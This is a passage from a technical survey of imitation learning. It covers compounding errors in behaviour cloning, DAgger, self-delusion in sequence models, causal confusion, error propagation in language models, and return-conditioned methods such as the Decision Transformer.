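In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data had no examples of getting unstuck. DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, where the model's previous guess was only a small part of the input for the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary training on correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger.

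DAgger is still in common use. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard method for reducing compounding errors, and uses a variant, HG-DAgger, in which a person takes control when the robot needs help. DAgger's main drawbacks are the expert time it requires and the risk of letting an imperfect policy operate a real machine.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

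For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument for preferring interactive methods to cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that the penalty disappears when the expert is deterministic, the learner minimises log loss, the set of candidate policies contains the expert's, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

The quadratic calculation keeps the error rate per step fixed as episodes get longer. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. The policy and the expert are in identical states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, and the change of states that causes trouble in the step-by-step argument does not affect it. If the policy departs from the expert in 5% of episodes, it loses at most 5% of the maximum return on average.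 That is 5 steps' worth of reward in a 100-step episode and 10 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the episode length doubles the maximum loss instead of quadrupling it.

Log loss keeps this probability low because adding up the log losses over an episode gives the negative log-probability of all the expert's actions in it. Minimising the total fits the distribution of whole episodes. For n recorded episodes, a maximum return of R and a finite set Π of candidate policies, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

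regret ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not depend on the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 episodes, it is about 14% of the maximum return at 95% confidence, whether an episode has 50 steps or 500. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, the number of candidates grows exponentially with H and the quadratic penalty can reappear. DAgger can help in that case if mistakes are recoverable. When all steps share parameters, no interactive method can improve on the bound for every set of policies, even if each mistake sets the policy back only one step.

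Training to minimise the number of disagreements with the expert also avoids the penalty if the learner fits the expert's data perfectly, but a small remaining training error can bring back the factor of H. Log loss is less sensitive to imperfect optimisation.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural network experts trained by reinforcement learning. The learner had the same architecture as the expert but new random weights, so it could represent the expert's policy. One task was Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and another was BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled rewards so that the expert's average return stayed the same. Regret in Walker2d was largely independent of the horizon. In BeamRider it fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because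 longer episodes contain more examples.

Regret did rise with the horizon on two other tasks, slightly in a simple driving game and more clearly in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the tasks becoming harder as the horizon grew. Their measurements of the experts' weights suggested that longer problems needed more complex policies, especially in the bracket task.

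The theory is also less favourable when the expert makes random choices, because regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. Halving it can therefore take four times as many episodes instead of twice as many. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of episodes needed can grow with the square of the horizon, and the same lower bound applies to interactive methods. The growth is linear if replacing the expert's choice with any other single action changes the expected return by no more than a fixed amount.

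### When no candidate policy matches the expert

The learner may be unable to represent the expert's policy, perhaps because it is a smaller network or sees only the current camera image when the expert used a longer history. Statisticians call this misspecification. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behaviour cloning's error depended strongly on the horizon in its experiments, while DAgger's depended on it less. Because Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks without misspecification, the 2025 paper suggests that misspecification may matter more than a shortage of data.

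Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in some cases, minimizing log loss can produce a policy whose distance from the expert is about H times that of the best candidate, where H is the number of steps in an episode. They measure distance by the squared Hellinger distance between two policies' distributions of whole episodes, which is zero if the distributions are identical. If the best candidate has a distance of 0.001 and episodes last 100 steps, the chosen policy could have a distance of around 0.1, and more data would not reduce it.

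Log loss causes part of the trouble because it has no upper limit. A candidate policy might match the expert almost perfectly but give zero probability to an action that the expert takes once in a million episodes. If that action appears in the data, the candidate's loss is infinite, and a policy that is mediocre everywhere will have a lower loss.

A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator removes the dependence on the horizon. It compares every candidate with every other on whole episodes, using a score with fixed limits, and picks the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad. This needs no new data, but the search is impractical for large sets of policies. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose two cheaper changes to log loss:

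- Train several policies on separate parts of the data, then use the ρ-estimator to choose among these few. This protects against an unlucky sample.
- Mix a little of the expert's own probability for each action into the candidates' probabilities during training, which prevents extreme losses. It requires access to the expert's probabilities, which a designer has when copying a large model into a smaller one.

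Neither change removes the factor of H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for policies without shared parameters, no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid it in general, including some interactive methods. One weakness is that their construction puts the best candidate only 2⁻ᴴ from the expert, a mismatch far too small to worry an engineer. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better even for a simple family of sequence models. If there are only two possible tokens, more computation can reduce the factor to H divided by any chosen constant.

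### When actions are continuous

A steering angle can take any value in a range. If the expert turns the wheel by 3.2 degrees, a learned policy will almost never output exactly 3.2, so it departs from the expert in practically every episode. This makes bounds based on the probability of a departure useless, so the analysis has to consider whether small differences shrink or grow.

A copied policy's errors can grow very fast, even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from expert data alone has an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps H, than the best achievable error on the expert's data.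 For example, an error that doubled at every step would grow more than a millionfold in 20 steps.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the learner doesn't have enough data to tell the systems apart. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. A policy that does imitate the expert on the recorded data destabilises at least one of the systems, and small errors there grow exponentially. The argument depends only on the form of the learned policy, so using a different training algorithm, including reinforcement learning from a fixed log, cannot solve the problem. If the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential error in general.

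Simchowitz and colleagues find that the result for stable systems need not hold for more complicated policies. For example, a policy can use action chunking, which means it outputs several actions at once and carries them all out before receiving a new observation. A diffusion policy instead produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. In a simulation of one of their difficult systems, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and outputting actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the errors further. Applying no control caused larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than any learned policy, because the system settled down by itself.

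*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that ordinary cloning error can grow as 2ᴴ and that chunking reduces this growth. A policy that decides at every step, but bases each decision on an older state, gets exactly the same reduction. Both policies react later to the effects of their own mistakes. The benefit could therefore come from predicting actions from past states. Having fewer decisions in which to go wrong, which is how engineers often explain chunking, may not be necessary.

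Better data can help too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works, with limited compounding of errors, if the expert's episodes are sufficiently spread out and the expert keeps the system stable. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, such episodes give the learner examples from around the expert's usual path. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends looking for the causes of imitation failures in data coverage, chunk length, training choices and distribution shift, instead of blaming supervised learning itself, and testing policies on complete tasks as well as on held-out demonstrations.

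### Learning the expert's values instead of its policy

Interaction with the expert can also make the learner's task simpler. Suppose an expert driver chooses between two equally good lanes by a complicated habit. A cloned policy has to reproduce the habit, but a learner that knows the lanes are equally good can use either.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) construct an extreme case. The expert sees a string of n binary digits and has three actions, two safe and equally valuable and one unsafe. It uses a hidden rule to choose a safe action for each string. For strings of ten digits, a set of policies that covers every possible rule needs at least 2¹⁰¹³ members. The action values are the same whichever rule the expert uses, and they belong to a family of functions with only two adjustable numbers.

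Their algorithm, OVI, exploits this difference without seeing any rewards. It starts from an identity for the regret, in which Q is the expert's action value and the average is over states that the learner reaches:

regret = Σₕ E[Qₕ(s, expert's action) − Qₕ(s, learner's action)]

OVI handles the steps of an episode in order. At each step, it runs the policy learned so far to collect states and queries the expert for actions in them. It then searches a set of candidate value functions for the one that gives the expert's actions the greatest advantage over the learner's, and makes the learner more likely to choose actions that this function rates highly. After many repetitions, no candidate gives the expert much of an advantage. If the true Q is among the candidates, the regret must then be small, even if the learner still chooses differently from the expert.

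The number of expert queries depends on the size of the set of value functions, not the set of policies. But the basic bound grows with the fifth power of the horizon, and halving the acceptable regret multiplies the bound by 16.

Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general for a learner that relies on values. Viano and colleagues describe two-step problems with only two candidate value functions, where any learner without interaction needs more expert episodes as the number of states grows. A learner relying on values may take an action that seems as good as the expert's but leads somewhere the expert never went. An interactive learner can query the expert there. Demonstrations can be enough if they cover the relevant states well, though Viano and colleagues do not think such coverage is easy to achieve in practice. Cloning still works offline if the learner can represent the expert's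 policy.

They tested OVI on four standard control tasks by shrinking the learner's network. The expert had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two layers of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2. Methods without interaction received 10 expert episodes, while DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's own episodes. Each test used 50 random seeds. The researchers rescaled returns so that the expert scored 1 and a very poor policy scored 0:

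| Task | Expert's return (score 1) | Poor policy's return (score 0) |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 8 |
| Acrobot | −77.1 | −500 |
| LunarLander | 270 | −600 |
| Pendulum | −176.6 | −1,650 |

With 64 units per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the network shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with two units per layer. These tests used a simplified version of OVI, with a single policy for all steps and training on a mixture of expert and learner episodes. Viano and colleagues have not established whether OVI would help with language models. Developers of these models already use on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model labels the student's own outputs.

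The reason for OVI's advantage seemed to vary between tasks. In CartPole and Acrobot, the methods that learned values, including the offline method SPOIL, clearly beat those that copied actions. In LunarLander and Pendulum, the two interactive methods, OVI and DAgger, did best, so access to the expert appeared to matter more than learning values.

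## When a model mistakes its own actions for evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item in a sequence from all the earlier ones. Once it starts to act, some of those earlier items are its own actions. This causes errors if the experts in its training data relied on latent context, which is information they had but the data don't include. An expert's action is evidence about the latent context, but an action the model chose without that information is not. The model's learned probabilities don't distinguish between the two, so it treats its own actions as evidence too. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the resulting errors self-delusions in *Shaking the foundations*. They can occur even if the model predicts the experts perfectly.

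### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box. A log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. About half the entries are therefore "box 1, prize" and the rest are "box 2, prize".

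A model trained on this log predicts the expert well. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert picks box 1, it assigns probability 1 to a prize, which is correct because the expert picks box 1 only when the prize is there.

Now suppose the model has to choose. It samples from its prediction of the expert, so it picks a box at random. If it picks box 1, the calculation that worked for the expert again puts the probability of a prize at 1, but the true probability is 1/2. The choice is as good as any other, since nothing shows where the prize is, but the forecast is wrong. A system relying on it might pay the full value of the prize for the unopened box.

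A causal graph shows where the error comes from. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the chosen box and o its contents. In the expert's log, an arrow runs from θ to a, because the expert knew the location. Arrows also run from θ to o and from a to o, because what is in the opened box depends on both. The expert's choice is therefore evidence about its own cause, θ, and Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

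Here 1 and 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in it and when it isn't.

When the model picks at random, the location has no influence on the choice. An intervention, written do(a), represents this by deleting the arrow from θ to a. The probability of picking box 1 is now ½ wherever the prize is, so

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The arrows into o remain. To predict the contents, one averages over the two possible locations:

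P(prize | do(a=1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The log alone isn't enough to establish that this second calculation is right. Suppose the expert picked a box first and an assistant then hid the prize in it. The log would look the same, but the arrow would run from a to θ, and picking box 1 would cause the prize to be there. Ortega and colleagues use a reversed arrow like this to show that working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing the causal structure.

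Control theory and reinforcement learning avoid the error because they don't treat actions as random variables in the model of the environment. Ortega and colleagues describe an action in these fields as an index that selects one distribution from a family, as a page number selects one table from a book. Selecting a page is not evidence about anything. A sequence model assigns probabilities to actions as well as outcomes, which makes it possible to apply Bayes' rule to its own action as if the action were evidence.

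### Longer sequences and Thompson sampling

In a sequence of decisions, the error can recur after every action. There are two ways to update the probability of a context θ after an action and an observation (∝ means "is proportional to"):

- with the action as evidence, P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ, a);
- with the action as an intervention, P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ, a).

The only difference is the factor P(a|θ), the probability that the expert would have taken the action in context θ.

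Ortega and colleagues illustrate this mistake with a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know which is best plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the best one, so this loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. If the imitator treats its own play as an expert's, it multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2 and becomes more confident that machine 3 is best, despite the loss.

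Starting from 20%, the probability that machine 3 is the best becomes:

| Result on machine 3 | Own play treated as evidence | Own play treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 82% | 43% |
| Loss | 33% | 8% |

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. When the imitator treated its own actions as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run, played the same wrong machine 19 times in another, and played a different wrong machine 14 times in the third. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried several machines in every run and chose the best one in at least four of the last five plays. Three runs are a small sample, but the table shows why the imitator can keep playing a bad machine, since playing it raises its probability even when the play loses.

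The corrected rule for choosing the next action is

P(next a | do(past a), past o) = Σ P(next a|θ) P(θ | do(past a), past o)

with the sum over all contexts θ. One can follow this rule without calculating the sum. It is enough to draw a context at random from the current probabilities and then act as the expert would in that context. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against the use of what has worked so far. It tries out each possible context about as often as that context is likely to be the true one, so it explores widely at first and less as observations accumulate. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the causal structure instead of proposing it as a rule of thumb, and they cite proofs that it converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

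### Factual and counterfactual signals

A trained network usually can't calculate an intervention, because it has learned only the probability of the next item given the earlier ones. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training so that these ordinary predictions come out right:

1. The trainer draws a context at random and shows it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. The learner gives a probability for each possible action and samples one, which becomes part of the history.
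3. The expert states which action it would have taken. The learner's loss is the log loss on that answer. This is the counterfactual signal, because the expert's action never happens.
4. The environment responds to the learner's action, and the learner's loss is the log loss on its prediction of the response. This is the factual signal.

Suppose we change the example so that a player must name a box twice before opening either. In the expert's log, the second choice always matches the first, so a model trained on the log learns to repeat itself with probability 1. In the new procedure, the learner makes the first choice at random. Whichever box it names, the expert names box 1 as the second choice half the time and box 2 the other half. Log loss is lowest when the learner gives each box a probability of 1/2, which is the correct prediction under an intervention.

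The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger was designed to handle unfamiliar states, and Ortega and colleagues note that it helps less once the learner predicts the expert's action distribution exactly. A larger model or dataset does not remove the bias from latent context.

The expert has to be available during training. If the learner picks box 2 but the recorded expert picked box 1, the recording doesn't contain what would have happened after the learner's choice. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 when that recording was made. Even a log of every possible sequence would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the latent context.

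Another remedy is for the model to act and then train on the results. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates these delusions without an expert. They show that it also reduces a parallel error about the model's own future policy. In the box example, a new log of the model's random choices would contain a frog about half of the time, so retraining would correct the forecast. The new data must include feedback from the environment. Ortega and colleagues warn that if only a language model's own text goes back into its training data, retraining will confirm its delusions, because nothing in the data contradicts them.

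### When the problem disappears

If the boxes had labels showing their contents, the model could read the location before choosing. Its choice would then add no information about the location, so the model would make the same forecast whether it treated the choice as evidence or as an intervention. The same is true whenever observations reveal the latent context. For instance, a delivery van's log might omit the destination but include camera images of the address on the parcel. Ortega and colleagues think observations in many domains are rich enough to limit the problem in this way.

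Self-delusion also can't arise if the expert used only information the learner has. One such case is a Markov decision process in which the learner sees the full state and the expert's policy is the same at every step.

Observations that arrive after an action can also limit the error. If the best slot machine always paid and the others never did, a single loss would rule a machine out and the factor of six would make no difference, though the model's forecast before the first result could still be wrong. The problem is worst when observations carry little information about the context and the model cannot gather more.

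### Causal confusion

An imitator can also go wrong by relying on something that merely accompanies the expert's action. Researchers call this causal confusion, and a well-known example is a car's brake light, associated with de Haan and colleagues (2019). Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes a driving policy whose input includes the dashboard as well as the road. The brake indicator is on most of the time the expert is braking, so the policy may learn to brake when the indicator is on. But braking causes the light, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on may never start to brake.

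In this example the imitator has the information it needs, since the hazard is visible on the road, but its training data don't show clearly which input to use. In the box example, the model's probabilities are exactly right for the expert's log, and the error comes from applying them to the model's own choice. Choosing better inputs can solve the brake-light problem but not the box problem, because the available inputs don't reveal where the prize is.

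The two difficulties can occur together. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot walking through a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator doesn't, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also affects the robot's movement, so compass readings and the expert's turns are correlated in the demonstrations. When the wind changes, the correlation no longer holds, and a robot whose policy relies on the compass walks into walls.

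Tagor and colleagues use a causal graph to decide which inputs are safe. They keep the robot's position, joint angles and velocities, and drop the compass. Imitation methods that ignored the graph had success rates near zero, while the two new algorithms, which also gathered their own experience in the simulator, averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across the tasks. Behaviour cloning with the safe inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze but only 71% in a large one, because small errors still compounded. The researchers supplied the graph and designed the conditions to change after training, so the experiments don't show how often correlations learned in training break in practice.

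### Imitating an expert who knows more

Demonstrations are generally confounded when the learner's data omits something the expert saw, according to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This means that some unseen variable affects both the expert's actions and what happens next. Shao separates two kinds of unseen variable. In the example of airline tickets, the pricing expert knows about seasonal demand and coming events, which the log omits. The recorded prices also change with operating costs that the expert didn't know about when setting the profit margin. An imitator should reproduce the response to demand but not the random price changes caused by costs.

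Cloning the prices from their full history doesn't achieve this. Costs persist for a while, so recent prices contain information about the current cost noise, and the clone copies it. Shao assumes that the noise simply adds to the expert's intended action and that noise at times k steps apart is independent. History from at least k steps ago then carries no information about the current noise. If h is the history and π(h) the imitator's action, Shao looks for a policy that satisfies

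E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

This means that the policy's errors must average zero for every possible older history. For a deterministic expert and an episode of H steps, Shao proves that the learned policy's regret to the expert is at most

H²(cεν + 2δ)

Here ε measures how far the policy is from satisfying the condition, ν is larger when the older history is less informative about the recent history, c describes the noise, and δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history does not reveal. More data can reduce ε but not δ. With δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the second term alone is 20, while the maximum return is 100. Because the limit on δ applies at every step, including the first, the bound is informative only if the observations reveal the context almost immediately. In the box example, the observations reveal nothing about the context before the choice.

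Shao tested the method on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated walking robots whose target speed only the expert could see. The method achieved the highest average reward among the imitation methods. Behaviour cloning did little better than random actions in the ticket task, even with access to the history. When the noise in that task lasted 20 steps, Shao's method did about as well as one that ignored the expert's private information.

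Shao's framework includes, as special cases, earlier results for contexts that only the expert sees and for noise that nobody sees. Shao also classes Ortega and colleagues' latent variable as noise, but this doesn't fit the box example. The expert in that example knows where the prize is, which makes its choice informative, whereas noise makes an expert's recorded actions less informative about the right choice.

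### Evidence from language models

Language models seem prone to self-delusion because people who write text often know things that the text doesn't state. Douglas and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". A name in the text would normally come from someone who had checked, so once the guess is part of the text, the model's later predictions treat Maxwell as the author. Ortega and colleagues open with another invented example, a chat in which a restaurant's assistant keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has said that the menu is tacos.

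A direct test would compare a model's confidence in a guess after it has made the guess, after a knowledgeable person has made the same guess, and before anyone has. Self-delusion would make the first two confidence levels similar. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came close to this test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with the first answer either visible or hidden. In most versions, the models also received advice, supposedly from another model. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. Without any advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible.

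Seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about the city, so the extra confidence was unjustified, as in the box example. But the extra confidence disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. That should not have happened if the model had been treating the answer as if a knowledgeable writer had written it. A preference for staying consistent with its own earlier statements fits the results better.

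Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran a test closer to the Maxwell example. They took 111 wrong answers from three language models, replaced the first false fact in each and had the model write the rest again. With the correct fact, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. A different false fact reduced later errors about as much, so the benefit did not depend on the replacement being true. When asked separately, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly, which rules out the idea that they could usually produce the correct fact and an early mistake prevented it. The original wording clearly influenced what followed, but the experiment doesn't establish that the models treated it as evidence from an informed author.

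Errors can also spread when no fact is hidden. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. The researchers planted wrong totals in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The prompt contained everything needed for the task, so the models had no missing fact to guess. Those that became less accurate may instead have been continuing the pattern of an error-prone writer, which is close to the explanation Sinha and colleagues suggest.

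In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that in longer answers, a false claim was more likely after another false claim than after a true one. The ratio between these two error rates rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer false claims overall, but the ratio rose because their error rate fell faster after true claims than after false ones. Chakrabarti also adjusted the models' word probabilities between a false claim and the next claim, which prevented 21–60% of the false claims that would have followed. The adjustment used a stronger model's probabilities, so it added outside knowledge as well as interrupting the sequence.

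Current models also repeat some of their invented references later in a conversation. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of false claims in multi-turn conversations, measured the share of incorrect references in a model's first answer that reappeared later. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2. These figures don't show whether the first answer influenced the later ones or the model simply tends to invent the same reference twice.

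A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can distinguish them from other people's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that models can do this after the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was less uncertain about the next token when reading its own responses than when reading those of four other models. The version without the additional training showed almost no difference. The experiments did not test whether recognising its own text prevents a model from drawing false conclusions from it. The greater certainty could be justified, or it could arise because the model mistakes its own words for evidence.

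## Choosing actions by conditioning on success

Behaviour cloning copies the actions in a log whether or not they worked. But a log often includes how each episode turned out, and supervised learning can use this information if the model takes the outcome as an extra input. The model then learns which actions accompanied high returns and which accompanied low ones. After training, a user enters a high return, and the program takes the action that the model predicts. Such a model is called a return-conditioned policy. *RvS* (2021) describes a more general version, in which the outcome can also be a state that the episode reached later.

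### The Decision Transformer

The best-known method of this kind comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and gave it sequences of the form

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. One can calculate it from the log of a finished episode. During training, the model predicts each action from the items before it, including the return-to-go and state at the same step. The loss is log loss for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. Training the model to predict states and returns as well did not improve its actions.

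To use the model, one follows these steps:

1. Choose a target return, say 10, and enter it with the starting state.
2. Take the action that the model predicts.
3. Subtract the reward received from the target. After a reward of 3, the new target is 7.
4. Enter the new target and the new state, and repeat until the episode ends.

The model never estimates action values or compares the consequences of different actions, but it can still do better than the behaviour in its data. Chen and colleagues trained the model on random walks through a network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. When they asked for the highest return the model predicted was possible, it produced shortest paths.

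If the outcome is simply success or failure and data are unlimited, Bayes' rule gives the policy exactly:

p(a|s, success) = π(a|s) × p(success|s, a) / p(success|s)

Here π is the policy that produced the log. The denominator is the same for every action, so the new probability is proportional to π(a|s) p(success|s, a). Suppose the recorded players chose two actions equally often, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 30%. The conditioned policy takes the better action with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. This raises the success rate from 60% to 75%, but always taking the better action would raise it to 90%.

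A policy conditioned on success can do much worse when the good action is rare in the data. In one version of an example from *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022), the good action succeeds 99% of the time but players take it only 1% of the time, while the bad action succeeds 1% of the time and players take it 99% of the time. Each action accounts for half of all successes, so the conditioned policy chooses each with equal probability.

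### The three-card game

When estimated from a log, the factor p(success|s, a) depends on what happens after the action, including the later choices of whoever produced the data. Douglas and colleagues show how this can lead a model that predicts its data perfectly to choose badly. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Picking three diamonds is the best strategy because it always gives a reward of 1. Picking a heart first gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the player picks next, and every other sequence gives no reward.

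Suppose the training data come from players who pick at random. After a diamond, they win only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which happens a quarter of the time. After a heart, they win half of the time. The rule gives

P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3

So the conditioned model picks a heart first two times out of three. If it starts with a diamond, it always picks diamonds for the other two cards, because every winning sequence that starts with a diamond continues that way. Starting with a diamond would therefore guarantee this model a win, but its first choice reflects how often random players win after a diamond. The model acts as if a less competent player will make its later decisions, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

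Their remedy is to let the model play, record the results and train it again on the winning games. In the new data, a diamond first always wins and a heart first still wins half of the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond:

| Player | Odds of diamond to heart | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 0.375 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1:2 | 0.667 |
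| After one retraining | 1:1 | 0.75 |
| After two | 2:1 | 0.833 |
| After three | 4:1 | 0.9 |

A planner that works backwards from the last card picks the diamond in one pass, because a diamond is worth 1 if good play follows and a heart is worth 0.5.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy if the original players had some chance of taking every action in every state. They tested this on tic-tac-toe by training a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games. They then conditioned it on winning, had it play an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it on 10,000 of its own games at a time. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining and 0.83 after two. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68. The difference between the model's predictions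 with and without conditioning on a win did not shrink steadily, but the proof only shows that it disappears in the limit. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning how its actual opponent behaved, because a list containing every possible game once has a larger share of long games than random play produces.

A second experiment tested hidden observations, the source of the self-delusions in the box example. The player had to open a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. Ten digits of the code were fixed and five varied, and only the experts in the data knew those five. The pretrained model wrongly predicted that the lock would open once the remaining switches were flipped, as it always had for the experts. Retraining on the model's own attempts cut a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining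 mainly corrected the model's forecasts. A model trained only on random attempts, without the expert data, opened 0.05%.

### How much one round can improve a policy

Conditioning on success has a guarantee that many methods lack. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning on a success-or-failure outcome never lowers the success rate. He also shows that the improvement at each state depends on how much success rates vary between the actions that the original policy takes there. If Q is the chance of success after an action, the relative gain in the first-order measure of improvement equals

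(standard deviation of Q / mean of Q)²

The change in the policy, measured by chi-squared divergence, equals the same quantity. The policy therefore stays almost the same if the actions make little difference to success. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the original policy takes each half of the time. The formula gives (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, so the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. This increase is only 1% of the possible improvement, although a learner with enough data could identify the better action and take it every time.

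Repetition helps, but it can be slow. In a problem with one decision, k rounds multiply each action's original probability by its success rate raised to the power k. In Russo's example, the better action reaches a probability of 99% only after 230 rounds.

Russo left open whether repeated conditioning always leads to the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that it does for a broad class of decision problems, but only among the actions that the original policy sometimes takes. The overlap condition therefore applies here too, because an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero in every round. For problems with one decision, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best available result grows no faster than log(1/ε). When there are many decisions and later rewards count for less, their bound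 on the number of rounds is a power of 1/ε that depends on the problem.

These results assume exact probabilities. A network trained on a finite log only approximates them, particularly for actions and outcomes that are rare.

### Mistaking luck for skill

In the card game, the conditioned model undervalues the best action. When outcomes depend on chance, conditioning on a return can also make bad actions look good. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions, which the players in the data choose equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time, but its losses the rest of the time bring its average down to −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1.

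Among the episodes with a return of 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain the first gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, so its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not help, since the proportions are correct. The error arises because selecting episodes with a return of 1 removes every episode in which the gamble lost. The model can copy the winners' actions, but this does not reproduce the chance outcomes that made them win. The error can occur even when the learner sees everything the players saw, as it does here.

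The example is compatible with Russo's guarantee, since the conditioned policy gets a return of exactly 1 five times out of six, while the players in the data get it half of the time. But conditioning on that return treats a small loss and a ruinous one as the same failure. Russo makes a similar point about conditioning on returns above a threshold. A high threshold can increase the difference between actions and so speed up improvement, but it also replaces the real objective with a different one.

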